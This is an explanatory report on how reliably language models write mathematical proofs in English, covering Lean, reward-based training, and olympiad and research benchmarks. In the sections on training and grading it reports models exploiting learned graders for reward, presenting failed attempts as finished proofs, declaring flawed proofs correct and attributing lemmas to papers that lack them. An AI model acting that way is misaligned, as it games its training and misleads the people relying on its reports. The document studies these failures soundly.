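# Can language models write reliable mathematical proofs in English, and do the conventions of mathematical prose help?

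## What is an informal proof, and how does a language model write one?

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement must be true, given definitions and facts that its readers already accept. Mathematicians write nearly all of their proofs for other mathematicians, in ordinary language mixed with symbols. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write proofs like these too. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world contest for school pupils, with proofs written in natural language. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) describes the progress from that result to research-level results in 2026. Liu, who builds such systems, warns that they write just as fluently when they are wrong, so a reader cannot judge a proof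 by how well it reads.

### One theorem, written twice

An informal proof is a proof written for human readers, in ordinary language and symbols, that leaves out routine steps. For example, an integer is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some integer k, so the equation 7 = 2·3 + 1 proves that 7 is odd.

> **Theorem.** The square of an odd integer is odd.
>
> **Proof.** Let n be an odd integer. Then there exists an integer k such that n = 2k + 1. Hence n² = (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, so n² is odd.

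Any mathematician would accept this proof, but it leaves a fair amount to the reader. It doesn't justify the expansion of the square or state that 2k² + 2k is an integer, which the last step requires. If fractions were allowed, 4 would be odd too, since 4 = 2·(3/2) + 1. The letter k also stands for whatever integer works in the definition but for one particular integer in the proof, where the integer that makes n² odd is 2k² + 2k. The textbook chapter *Parity and divisibility* warns students about this difference and calls the letter in the definition a "throwaway" variable that lasts only as long as its sentence.

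Longer proofs leave out far more detail. In *Thinking Machines*, a review of mathematical reasoning by language models, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) point out that ordinary mathematical writing has no fixed set of logical rules, and that even very rigorous prose omits large amounts of logical detail.

A formal proof is written in a fixed symbolic language and is complete enough for a computer to check every step. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) restates the mathematician David Hilbert's classic definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, where each is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". Nesterov adds that, to his knowledge, no mathematician has ever tried to submit an article in that form.

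Proof assistants make the job bearable. Lean, the most widely used in work on AI, is a programming language and a program for writing and checking formal proofs. With Lean's mathematical library loaded, the theorem about odd squares looks like this:

```
def odd (a : ℤ) : Prop := ∃ k : ℤ, a = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (hn : odd n) : odd (n ^ 2) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn
  use 2 * k ^ 2 + 2 * k
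  rw [hk]
  ring
```

- The `def` line defines "odd". The symbol ℤ stands for the integers and ∃ for "there exists". `Prop` marks the result as a statement, something true or false. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, explains that one proves a statement of this sort by supplying a witness, meaning an actual value of k that works.
- The `theorem` line gives the theorem a name, takes an integer n, and takes the assumption that n is odd under the label `hn`. The claim follows the last colon, and `by` opens the proof.
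- `obtain` unpacks the assumption into an integer k and the fact `hk`, which is n = 2k + 1. The prose version has "Then there exists an integer k" at this point.
- `use` supplies 2k² + 2k as the witness for n². It remains to show that n² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.
- `rw [hk]` rewrites n as 2k + 1, which leaves (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.
- `ring` proves that equation from the ordinary laws of algebra.

The last four lines are commands, which Lean users call tactics. Lean uses them to build a complete proof that includes every step, and a small core program, the kernel, checks it. This process also fills the gaps in the prose version. Lean records that k is an integer, so it can confirm that 2k² + 2k is one too, and the two uses of k can no longer conflict.

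In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, stresses that a user has to trust only the kernel. He demonstrates this by offering 2 as the witness that 3 is odd, which Lean rejects because 2·2 + 1 is not 3. In May 2026, he said Lean's mathematical library had more than 270,000 theorems.

### When is an informal proof correct?

A formal proof is correct if it follows the rules of its system, which the kernel can check. Under the usual standard, which philosophers call the Standard View, an informal proof is correct if someone could expand it into a formal one with enough work. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote two defenders of this view who differ on how much work is allowed. Jeremy Avigad holds that judging a proof correct is in effect judging that a formal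 derivation exists, even if finding it takes some invention. Yacin Hamami counts a proof as rigorous only if the translation is routine. A proof with a gap that takes an expert a week of fresh ideas to fill might satisfy Avigad but would not satisfy Hamami, and model-written proofs often have gaps whose size is debatable.

Some philosophers dispute the Standard View. Yehuda Rav and Brendan Larvor argue that an informal proof has content tied to its subject that the formal version loses, and Fenner Tanswell observes that one informal proof can have many different formal versions. Weatherall and Wolfson hold that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable to mathematicians. But they grant that something odd is going on when a proof resists formalisation, so the Standard View can still be used as a test for mistakes.

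### Writing one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Liu defines a model as a function p_θ that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To write, a computer draws one token according to the function's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and applies the function again to the longer text.

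Suppose the text so far is "Let n be an odd integer. Then there exists an integer k such that n =". This sentence is common in textbooks, so a trained model will give a high probability to "2" and then to "k". The procedure never looks up the definition of "odd" or tests whether the finished sentence is true. If the proof is correct, it is because the model's parameters make correct continuations likely.

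The first stage of training, pretraining, adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Much of what a model learns about mathematical prose comes from this stage. Asperti and colleagues point out that pretraining teaches a model to simulate the patterns of reasoning in human texts, and that its objective does not target reasoning itself. This distinction hardly matters for a theorem as familiar as the one about odd squares, but it does for an unfamiliar theorem, because the most natural next sentence may begin an argument that cannot be completed into a proof.

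Current models deal with this by writing a long working-out before the answer. They try small cases, start an argument, drop it when it fails and start another, and only then write out the proof for the reader. They generate the working-out token by token, just as they do the proof. It helps because each new token depends on all the text before it, so writing down a failed attempt can make a model less likely to repeat it.

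Many systems add a program that calls the model repeatedly. In Rethlas, an open-source system that Liu describes, one agent writes a proof as a series of lemmas (smaller results used to prove the main one). A second agent, which doesn't see the first agent's working, checks the proof and returns a list of errors, gaps and suggested repairs. The cycle repeats until the second agent finds no critical errors and no gaps. The finished proof may therefore be the tenth draft, but the model still writes each draft one token at a time.

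### What training can reward

Language models learn to produce long and useful working-out largely through reinforcement learning, or training by reward, which comes after pretraining. Pretraining alone does not produce it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to a problem, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

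*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a very simple version. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for following a required format. On a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box. A fixed rule checked whether that answer was right, but nobody scored the reasoning. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that the model's responses still kept getting longer during training and its final answers improved. The model had learned to reason at greater length because doing so led to more reward.

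All this depends on checking answers quickly. If the right answer is 204, a computer can easily compare it with the model's final answer, even for millions of attempts. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the method does not carry over to proofs. First, a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning or by luck. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and would earn the full reward if only final answers counted. Second, many theorems have no final answer to compare. For example, "Show that the square of an odd integer is odd" already states the conclusion.

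Comparing the whole text with a stored solution does not help either, because a program that measures resemblance can score a wrong proof above a correct one. An attempt to prove that the square of an odd number n is odd might read, "Let n = 2k + 1. Then n² = 4k² + 1 = 2(2k²) + 1, so n² is odd." The conclusion is true and the wording nearly matches the stored solution, but the proof is wrong because the expansion omits the term 4k. Another attempt might read, "Since n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, their product n² − 1 is even, so n² is odd." This proof is correct, but it shares hardly a phrase with the stored solution.

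Lean avoids this problem because the reward can be whether the kernel accepts the proof. A prose proof has to be read, and people cannot read millions of attempts. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a language model to grade proofs. Mathematical experts first marked a sample of model-written proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The grader learned to predict these marks, and its scores were then used as the reward to train a proof-writing model on 17,503 contest problems.

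Training a language model on proofs in prose carries the risk that it will learn to exploit its grader. *DeepSeek-R1* reports leaving learned graders out of its training on reasoning tasks because models had exploited them to get high scores without doing better work. A rule that checks a final numerical answer is much harder to fool than a model that reads a written proof. How well graders can tell right proofs from wrong ones also limits what the training can achieve.

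Shao and colleagues also ran into a problem of candour. When they asked their proof-writer to produce a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the separate grader easily found flaws. So they made the assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the model's own assessment)

A perfect proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the model marks it as worthless and correctly identifies the faults, and 0 if the model marks it as perfect. The model still scores highest by a wide margin when it solves the problem, but when it fails, it now scores higher by admitting the faults than by claiming the proof is perfect.

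### Two measures of reliability

If a model can decline to offer a proof, there are two ways to measure how often it is right. The success rate is the share of all problems that the model proves correctly. Precision is the share of the proofs it offers that are correct. If a model faces 100 problems, offers proofs for 50 and gets 40 of them right, its success rate is 40% and its precision is 80%.

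The success rate equals the precision multiplied by the share of problems for which the model offers a proof, here 0.8 × 0.5. If a model offers a proof for every problem, its success rate and precision are equal. Another model that offered proofs for all 100 problems and got 45 right would have a higher success rate, at 45%, but most of its proofs would be wrong.

Which figure matters more depends on the use. In a contest, a blank page and a worthless proof both score zero, so a contestant loses nothing by guessing, and the success rate is most of what matters. On an open problem, there is no known answer to check against, and an expert can spend days checking a wrong proof. Google DeepMind (2026) emphasizes that its research agent Aletheia can output that it has failed to solve a problem, and reports that this made researchers' work more efficient.

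*Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports eight independent trials of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The conjecture concerns how few distinct sums and products a finite set of numbers can have. Seven trials produced correct disproofs. In the eighth, the argument was still incomplete after a final round of review, and the model did not present it as finished, so none of the proofs it offered was wrong. All eight trials were on the same problem, so they are little evidence of how the model would do on others.

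Precision is also easy to inflate. A model that offers a proof for only one of 100 problems, and gets it right, has a precision of 100% but is nearly useless. If a system shows only the proofs that a grader accepts, its precision is the share of accepted proofs that are correct. A stricter grader may raise that share while rejecting correct proofs along with incorrect ones.

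## How often are model-written proofs right when experts grade them on set problems?

On school olympiad problems, the best models went from writing almost no correct proofs in March 2025 to earning perfect scores in July 2026. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people with olympiad or university training graded whole proofs. Set problems suit this kind of test because they already have solutions, so graders don't have to solve them first. The models in the early studies offered a proof for almost every problem, so their success rate and precision were nearly equal.

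### Under 5% in March 2025

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a school contest with six proof problems. They began within hours of the problems' release, so the first models tested could not have trained on them. Each model tried each problem four times. The four graders had all been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them marked each proof out of 7, with partial credit, so a perfect paper scored 42.

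Seven of the models averaged between 0.9 and 2.0 points, which is under 5%. Only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3 points, or about 25%. Later versions of the paper added newer models, and the best of these, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 12.6 points, or 30%. Nearly all the points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest.

These scores are out of date and don't describe current models. The observation behind the word "bluff" in the title is less dated. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but these models almost always wrote up their attempts as finished proofs. Petrov and colleagues mention only two exceptions, both attempts in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution.

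### Five thousand graded proofs

Six problems are too few to show much about how reliability varies. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from school olympiads and some from university contests. Over four weeks, thirteen judges with olympiad backgrounds labelled each proof correct or incorrect and gave a written reason. Their guidelines allowed minor omissions.

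The judges found 43% of the proofs correct. This figure mostly reflects how the team chose the problems, since they aimed for contests on which models would be right about half the time and added harder ones when the models did too well, so the results for individual contests are more informative. The best model on each contest proved 92% of the problems from the Irish olympiad, 68% from the Baltic Way (a contest for northern and central European countries), 35% of the USAMO problems in the main part of the corpus, and 18% from the IMO Shortlist (the candidate problems for the IMO). Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of 114 problems from the Putnam, a difficult North American contest for undergraduates, but the team had supplied the final answer wherever a problem had one.

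The models were still bluffing. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 admitted failure, and o3 wrote all but five of those.

The corpus also gives an idea of how far to trust the graders. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. Suppose each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

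(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p ≈ 0.05. An error rate of 5% sounds small, but it distorts very low and very high scores. If 10 of 100 proofs were really correct, judges like these would on average pass 9.5 of the correct ones and 4.5 of the 90 wrong ones, for a measured success rate of 14%. The true error rate may also be higher. Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because a judge overlooked an error, and if both judges overlook the same one, it counts as agreement.

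### Right answers without valid proofs

Many mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer. To find out how much this misses, Dekoninck and colleagues took 112 problems from four contests that score only answers, kept the solutions with correct answers, and had the judges read the reasoning.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy on final answers. When the judges also required a valid proof, accuracy fell by 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by almost 30% for o3. A correct proof accompanied 59.5% of o3's answers.

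A model can often get the right answer without a proof by spotting a pattern. For example, 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 equal 1², 2² and 3², so a model could guess that the first 100 odd numbers add up to 100², or 10,000. That is correct, but three cases don't prove the rule. Petrov and colleagues found that models' USAMO solutions repeatedly generalized from small numbers without proof.

They suspect that training is partly to blame, because models rewarded for boxing a final answer learn to look for something to box. USAMO Problem 5 asks for all positive integers with a certain property. The model QwQ correctly deduced that every even number works, but then rejected this answer and boxed the single number 2.

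### What the mistakes look like

Petrov's graders recorded the first serious error in each failed proof and sorted these errors into four classes:

- **Logic.** The argument contains a fallacy or an unjustified leap. This was the most common class. Claude 3.7, for example, derived an equation for one index and then asserted it for all of them. Models also called a step "trivial" when the whole proof depended on it.
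- **Assumption.** The proof relies on something unproven or false. In the geometry problem, o3-mini took a certain point to lie outside a circle, which it does not.
- **Creativity.** The whole approach is wrong. Problem 3 describes a game between Alice and Bob that Alice can always win, and most models tried to prove that Bob wins. A model often repeated the same wrong approach in all four attempts.
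- **Algebra and arithmetic.** The calculation is wrong. The original DeepSeek-R1 made such errors noticeably more often than the other models, but its May version made no critical ones.

The judges of the Open Proof Corpus found similar faults. Grok 3 Mini checked a claim about acute triangles in the equilateral case and on a numerical example, attributed the mismatches to rounding, and concluded that the claim was true for all acute triangles. In one geometry proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a triangle PBD with PB = PD, which makes the angles at B and D equal, but it equated the angles at P and D. When it appeared to be stuck, the same model also cited one geometry problem from the 2004 IMO Shortlist, which it did in more than 15 solutions, often to problems unrelated to geometry.

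Other errors are much easier to miss. One of DeepSeek-R1's proofs in the corpus concerns positive numbers a, b and c with abc = 1, and argues that

(a + b)/(a + b + 1) + (b + c)/(b + c + 1) + (c + a)/(c + a + 1) ≥ 2.

The main tool is the AM–GM inequality, which for three positive numbers says that x + y + z ≥ 3∛(xyz). With its routine steps filled in, the proof runs as follows:

1. By AM–GM, a + b + 1 ≥ 3∛(ab). The first fraction equals 1 − 1/(a + b + 1), so it is at least 1 − 1/(3∛(ab)). The other two fractions work the same way. *This is correct.*
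2. Since abc = 1, 1/∛(ab) equals ∛c. Adding the three bounds shows that the left side is at least 3 − S/3, where S = ∛a + ∛b + ∛c. *This is correct.*
3. By AM–GM again, S ≥ 3∛(∛a·∛b·∛c) = 3. *This is correct.*
4. Therefore the left side is at least 3 − 3/3 = 2. *This is wrong.* S has a minus sign in front of it, so a larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller. Step 3 shows that 3 − S/3 is at most 2.

The first three steps therefore show only that the left side is at least some number no bigger than 2, which doesn't prove that the left side is at least 2. For example, when a = 8, b = 1 and c = 1/8, S is 3.5 and the argument shows only that the left side is at least about 1.83.

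The actual sum in that example is about 2.32, and the inequality holds for all such a, b and c. A valid proof needs a better first step. Let x, y and z be the cube roots of a, b and c, so that xyz = 1. Then x³ + y³ ≥ xy(x + y), because the difference is (x + y)(x − y)². So a + b + 1 ≥ xy(x + y) + xyz = xy(x + y + z), which means 1/(a + b + 1) is at most z/(x + y + z). The three such bounds add up to 1, so the original sum is at least 3 − 1 = 2.

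DeepSeek-R1's version has a true conclusion, a standard method and three correct steps out of four. A tired grader could easily pass it.

### Gold medals in prose, and a harder test

OpenAI's model wrote five correct proofs at the July 2025 IMO and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a statement that the model worked in two sessions of 4.5 hours without tools or internet access. Liu notes that former IMO medalists, rather than the IMO, graded the proofs for OpenAI. An unreleased Google DeepMind system also solved five problems in prose and got the same score. Dawn (2025) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed DeepMind's score and said that graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow."

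Publicly available models did much worse, scoring below 40% on the same six problems in *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released contests. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that even the gold medals were less of an advance than they looked. The five solved problems were easy to medium by IMO standards and required only abilities that existing models had already shown, and neither system solved the one hard problem.

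*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes IMO-ProofBench, a harder test from Google DeepMind. Human experts marked each proof from 0 to 7 on 60 problems, 30 basic and 30 advanced. The basic problems are mostly rephrased existing problems. Of the advanced problems, 18 are new ones by IMO medalists, six are altered from the 2024 IMO, and six are taken unchanged from the 2025 USAMO. The table gives the share of available points that some of the models earned.

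| Model | Basic | Advanced (all 30) | New problems only | USAMO 2025 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (the IMO gold model) | 89.0% | 65.7% | 61.1% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 83.8% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 52.4% |
| Grok 4 (heavy) | not tested | 23.3% | 11.1% | 76.2% |
| o3 | 54.8% | 20.5% | 15.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5 | 59.0% | 20.0% | 15.9% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11.9% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 11.9% |

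The gold-medal model earned 83% of the points at the IMO but only 66% on the advanced set. Even the lower score may be slightly inflated, since Google used the benchmark while developing the model. Scores have risen since, and by March 2026 Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*, a page that collects published results, listed 91.9% on the advanced set for Google's research agent Aletheia. Such lists can mix marks from human experts and language models, so small differences between scores mean little.

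The last two columns of the table help show whether leaked problems raised scores. If a problem and its solution are in a model's training data, the model may be recalling the proof. Luong's team ran these tests between July and September 2025, months after the USAMO. Grok 4 (heavy) earned 76% of the points on the USAMO problems and 11% on the new ones. The USAMO problems can't simply have been much easier, because GPT-5 did almost as badly on them as on the new ones. A leak seems likely to explain much of Grok's USAMO score.

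Scores on only six problems can also vary widely by chance. Petrov's graders gave o3 an average of 9.1 points out of 42 on the 2025 USAMO, and Luong's gave it 22. Both groups appear to have used the same April 2025 version of o3, so it can't have learned the answers between the two tests. The 13-point difference must come from luck, settings or grading, and it is larger than the gaps between many of the models in either study.

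### University mathematics

University problems require more knowledge than olympiad problems, which use little beyond school mathematics, but often take less ingenuity. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 272 problems from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams in ten fields. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs, each within their own area of research. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The possible marks were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and a proof passed with 0.9 or more, which allowed for minor faults of exposition.

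Overall, 67.7% of the proofs passed. This figure understates what a good general model could do at the time, because it includes DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model built for writing Lean. Gemini 3.0 Pro had the highest pass rate, 86.4%, followed by GPT-5 Pro with 76.8%, but other models have since overtaken both.

Pass rates varied widely between fields. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both passed on every problem about ordinary differential equations, where proofs often follow a standard method. In combinatorics, where proofs often require a specially constructed object, Gemini's pass rate was 72.7%, Claude's was 27.3% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2's was 9.1%. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that models are good at retrieving templates and poor at constructing things. The graph theory results complicate this conclusion, because the field was much harder for Claude, which passed on three of the 19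 problems, than for Gemini, which passed on 17.

In analysis, the experts saw many proofs that deserved a score of 0.75 because they had a sound structure but one or two fatal gaps, such as treating pointwise convergence as uniform. A sequence of functions converges pointwise if its values converge at every point, possibly at very different speeds, and uniformly if one speed works for all points. Many theorems require uniform convergence. In other fields, models added convenient assumptions. One proof about algorithms assumed that an arbitrary graph was finite so that its induction would end, and a graph theory proof ignored the requirement that the graph be connected.

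Leaked solutions seem to have had little effect on these results. The team reworded every problem, then used an AI research tool to search the web for solutions. The tool found solutions for 88 problems and none for 126, and the rest were unclear. The pass rates for the two groups differed by about one percentage point. However, a solution could still be in a training set without being easy to find online.

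### Perfect scores in 2026

At the IMO in July 2026, two Chinese systems scored 42 out of 42. One was dots-note-3.0, from the social media company Xiaohongshu, or RedNote (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). The other was Huawei's assistant, called Celia in English and Xiaoyi in Chinese. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and had to submit solutions within a time limit. According to the same article, Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention and that the IMO's organisers received the solutions for grading.

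These reports don't make clear whether the two systems wrote their proofs in prose or in a formal language. Xiaohongshu describes its system as a large language model, so it probably wrote in prose. Huawei's system is less certain, because 0dev's *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* describes an agent that combines a language model with tools, which could include a proof assistant. Human grading doesn't rule out a formal language, since a system could find a proof in Lean and then translate it into English for the graders.

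A third entry, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), certainly used prose. The system was built on NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3 Ultra models and had no formal prover, external tools or internet access. The official graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, Problems 3 and 6. The system's own graders had estimated about 32, and so did a separate panel of models afterwards. Both gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6.

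That discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the many unofficial scores on the same exam. According to InternetUA, the investor Deedy Das reported on LinkedIn that four systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, had all scored 42. Cline, a company that makes a coding tool, reports in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* that the cheap open model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points under blind grading. Both results are plausible, but DeepSeek would miss gold if its score were two points too high.

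The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives a more careful account of five models' results on the 2026 problems, all of which came out after the models' training had ended. A different leading model audited each proof, and three former IMO medalists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems both in Anthropic's own coding agent and in AutoFyn, a program that runs a model over many rounds. None of the weaker models' 18 runs, in AutoFyn or in their makers' own agents, solved Problem 3. On the other problems, the program around a model still made a large difference. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its maker's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn.

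AutoFyn's graders gave 7 points for a complete proof and 0 if any essential step was missing. Under that rule, NVIDIA's system would have scored 28 at the IMO and missed the gold-medal cutoff. Official IMO graders give partial credit, and *A Brief Perspective from an IMO Coordinator* explains that for an incomplete proof they must judge consistently how big the gap is and how many points to deduct. Scores under the two rules are therefore not directly comparable.

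Someone has already proved the result in every contest problem, and the proof is short enough for a talented teenager to find and write down in a few hours. A contestant who is stuck knows that a proof exists, though this was not enough for NVIDIA's system on Problem 3, which kept searching beyond the time limit without improving. So even a perfect score under the strictest rule doesn't show whether a model can recognise that a statement it has been asked to prove is false, or that no known method is strong enough to prove it.

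## How reliable are model-written proofs of open research problems?

On research problems whose solutions experts had not yet published, the best AI system proved seven out of ten in June 2026 and nine out of ten in October. Models still fail most of the time on problems that nobody had solved, but they can try thousands of them. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of new results in one day. It withdrew three the next day, and mathematicians may need years to find out how many of the others are wrong.

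### Problems with private answers

Research problems are hard to use as tests. If a solution is on the internet, a model may find or remember it, and if nobody has a solution, experts may need months to judge an answer. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, uses problems that have been solved but whose solutions are not yet public. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented the first ten problems in February 2026. Its eleven authors took them from their own research, and most were lemmas from larger papers, with proofs of about five pages or less. They posted the answers in encrypted form, then released them with a written solution to each problem on 13 February.

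This first round was a pilot that anyone could enter, and nobody formally graded the results. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that in the team's own trials, the best public models proved two of the ten lemmas. Amateurs and professionals who linked several models together proved only one more. An unreleased OpenAI model appeared to prove five and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's proofs.

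The companies ran their own models, so outsiders couldn't verify how much human help the models had. Even the companies' specialists found the proofs hard to judge. According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, an automated news summary, one of the OpenAI proofs first thought correct was wrong.

The organisers of the second round ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules: publicly available models only, one attempt at each problem, 24 hours for all ten, and no human help. The contributors' own proofs ran to at most eight pages. Before the test, contributors tried their problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and those models solved none of the ten that went into the benchmark. The scores therefore come from problems that were hard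 for the models of April 2026, and the systems might well have done better on the ordinary lemmas that mathematicians need to prove.

### What "basically correct" meant

Thirty referees, all specialists in the fields of the problems, took part in the grading at Harvard in June. They knew the systems only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and two or three of them read each solution. They had four grades to choose from:

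- **Essentially flawless.** Any disagreement is about style.
- **Minor revisions.** The proof has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions.** The strategy may work, but carrying it out properly would take significant effort.
- **Reject.** The strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two grades counted as a pass, which Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* calls "basically correct". Some referees weren't sure how to distinguish minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to treat revisions as minor if they would trust a specialist to fix the gap without anyone reviewing the correction.

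This test resembles Hamami's standard that gaps in a rigorous proof must be routine to fill. The test allows mistakes, so a passing proof could still need repairs before Lean would accept a formal version. The referees also had to pass any correct, comprehensible proof, even if its writing or citations were bad.

Some solutions were borderline. Scientific American reported that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved six or seven of the ten problems and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. The organisers' later comparison with the October round implies scores of seven and five, respectively.

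### Nine out of ten in October

The third round, in October 2026, allowed problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. About 30 referees again graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. They now scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results for all five systems. The table also includes the two best systems from June and the precision calculated for each system.

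| Round | System | Proofs offered | Correct | Success rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | 9 | 7 | 70% | 78% |
| June | ChatGPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| October | ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 90% | 90% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 70% | 70% |
| October | MerLean | 10 | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| October | Siege | 5 | 3 | 30% | 60% |
| October | Humanize | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

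ProofCouncil, a program from a team led by researchers at ETH Zurich, runs an OpenAI model and can consult models from Anthropic and Google. In June it offered only nine proofs because a technical fault lost the tenth. MerLean, which also ran on GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone, so adding software around a model can make it perform worse.

Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). First Proof (2026) reports that all of Humanize's submissions contained major errors. The reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

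Ten problems give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. A system that could prove 60% of such problems would prove nine or more out of ten about 5% of the time, so ProofCouncil's true success rate could be well below 90%. The June and October problems were also different. But at least one system correctly proved each of the ten October problems, whereas in June no system made progress on Problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, even though ProofCouncil spent $951 on it.

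ProofCouncil's bill for all ten problems fell from about $3,200 to $1,888 between the rounds, and the bill for OpenAI's model on its own fell from $117 to $36.

### Giving models a reason to decline

The October scoring penalised wrong proofs so that systems would have a reason to leave a problem blank. Suppose a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. If a proof has probability q of being correct, offering it earns on average

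q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1,

which is positive only when q is above one half. A system should then offer a proof only if it is more likely right than wrong.

Only Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined any problems. It left five blank and got three of the other five right. Under the simplified scoring above, Siege would earn 3 − 2 = 1 point and MerLean 4 − 6 = −2, although MerLean solved more problems. GPT-6 Astra would earn 7 − 3 = 4 without declining anything. Declining problems didn't give Siege better precision than Astra, but the comparison isn't quite fair because only Astra could search the web.

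In June, by contrast, OpenAI supplied the prompt for ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, which included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". Some of the model's five failures may therefore reflect that instruction as well as the model's judgement of its own work.

### How research proofs go wrong

One of the June problems concerns a set of weights that add up to 1, each kept independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the kept weights total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are.

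The value p = 0.4 fails. Take three weights of 1/3 each. Their total reaches 0.4 only if at least two of them stay, and the probability of that is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

which is less than 0.4. The same three weights rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2.

The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, had only a partial answer. They had proved the property for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a well-known conjecture about sums of numbers. ProofCouncil did not find that connection, but it ruled out every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved the property for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6, which seems to be new. All three referees recommended minor revisions.

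A system from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which used the same main model, also ruled out the larger values. But the rest of its proof depended on a lemma that the referees disproved with a counterexample. The system had attributed that lemma and another to published papers, but neither seems to appear in them. All three referees rejected the proof.

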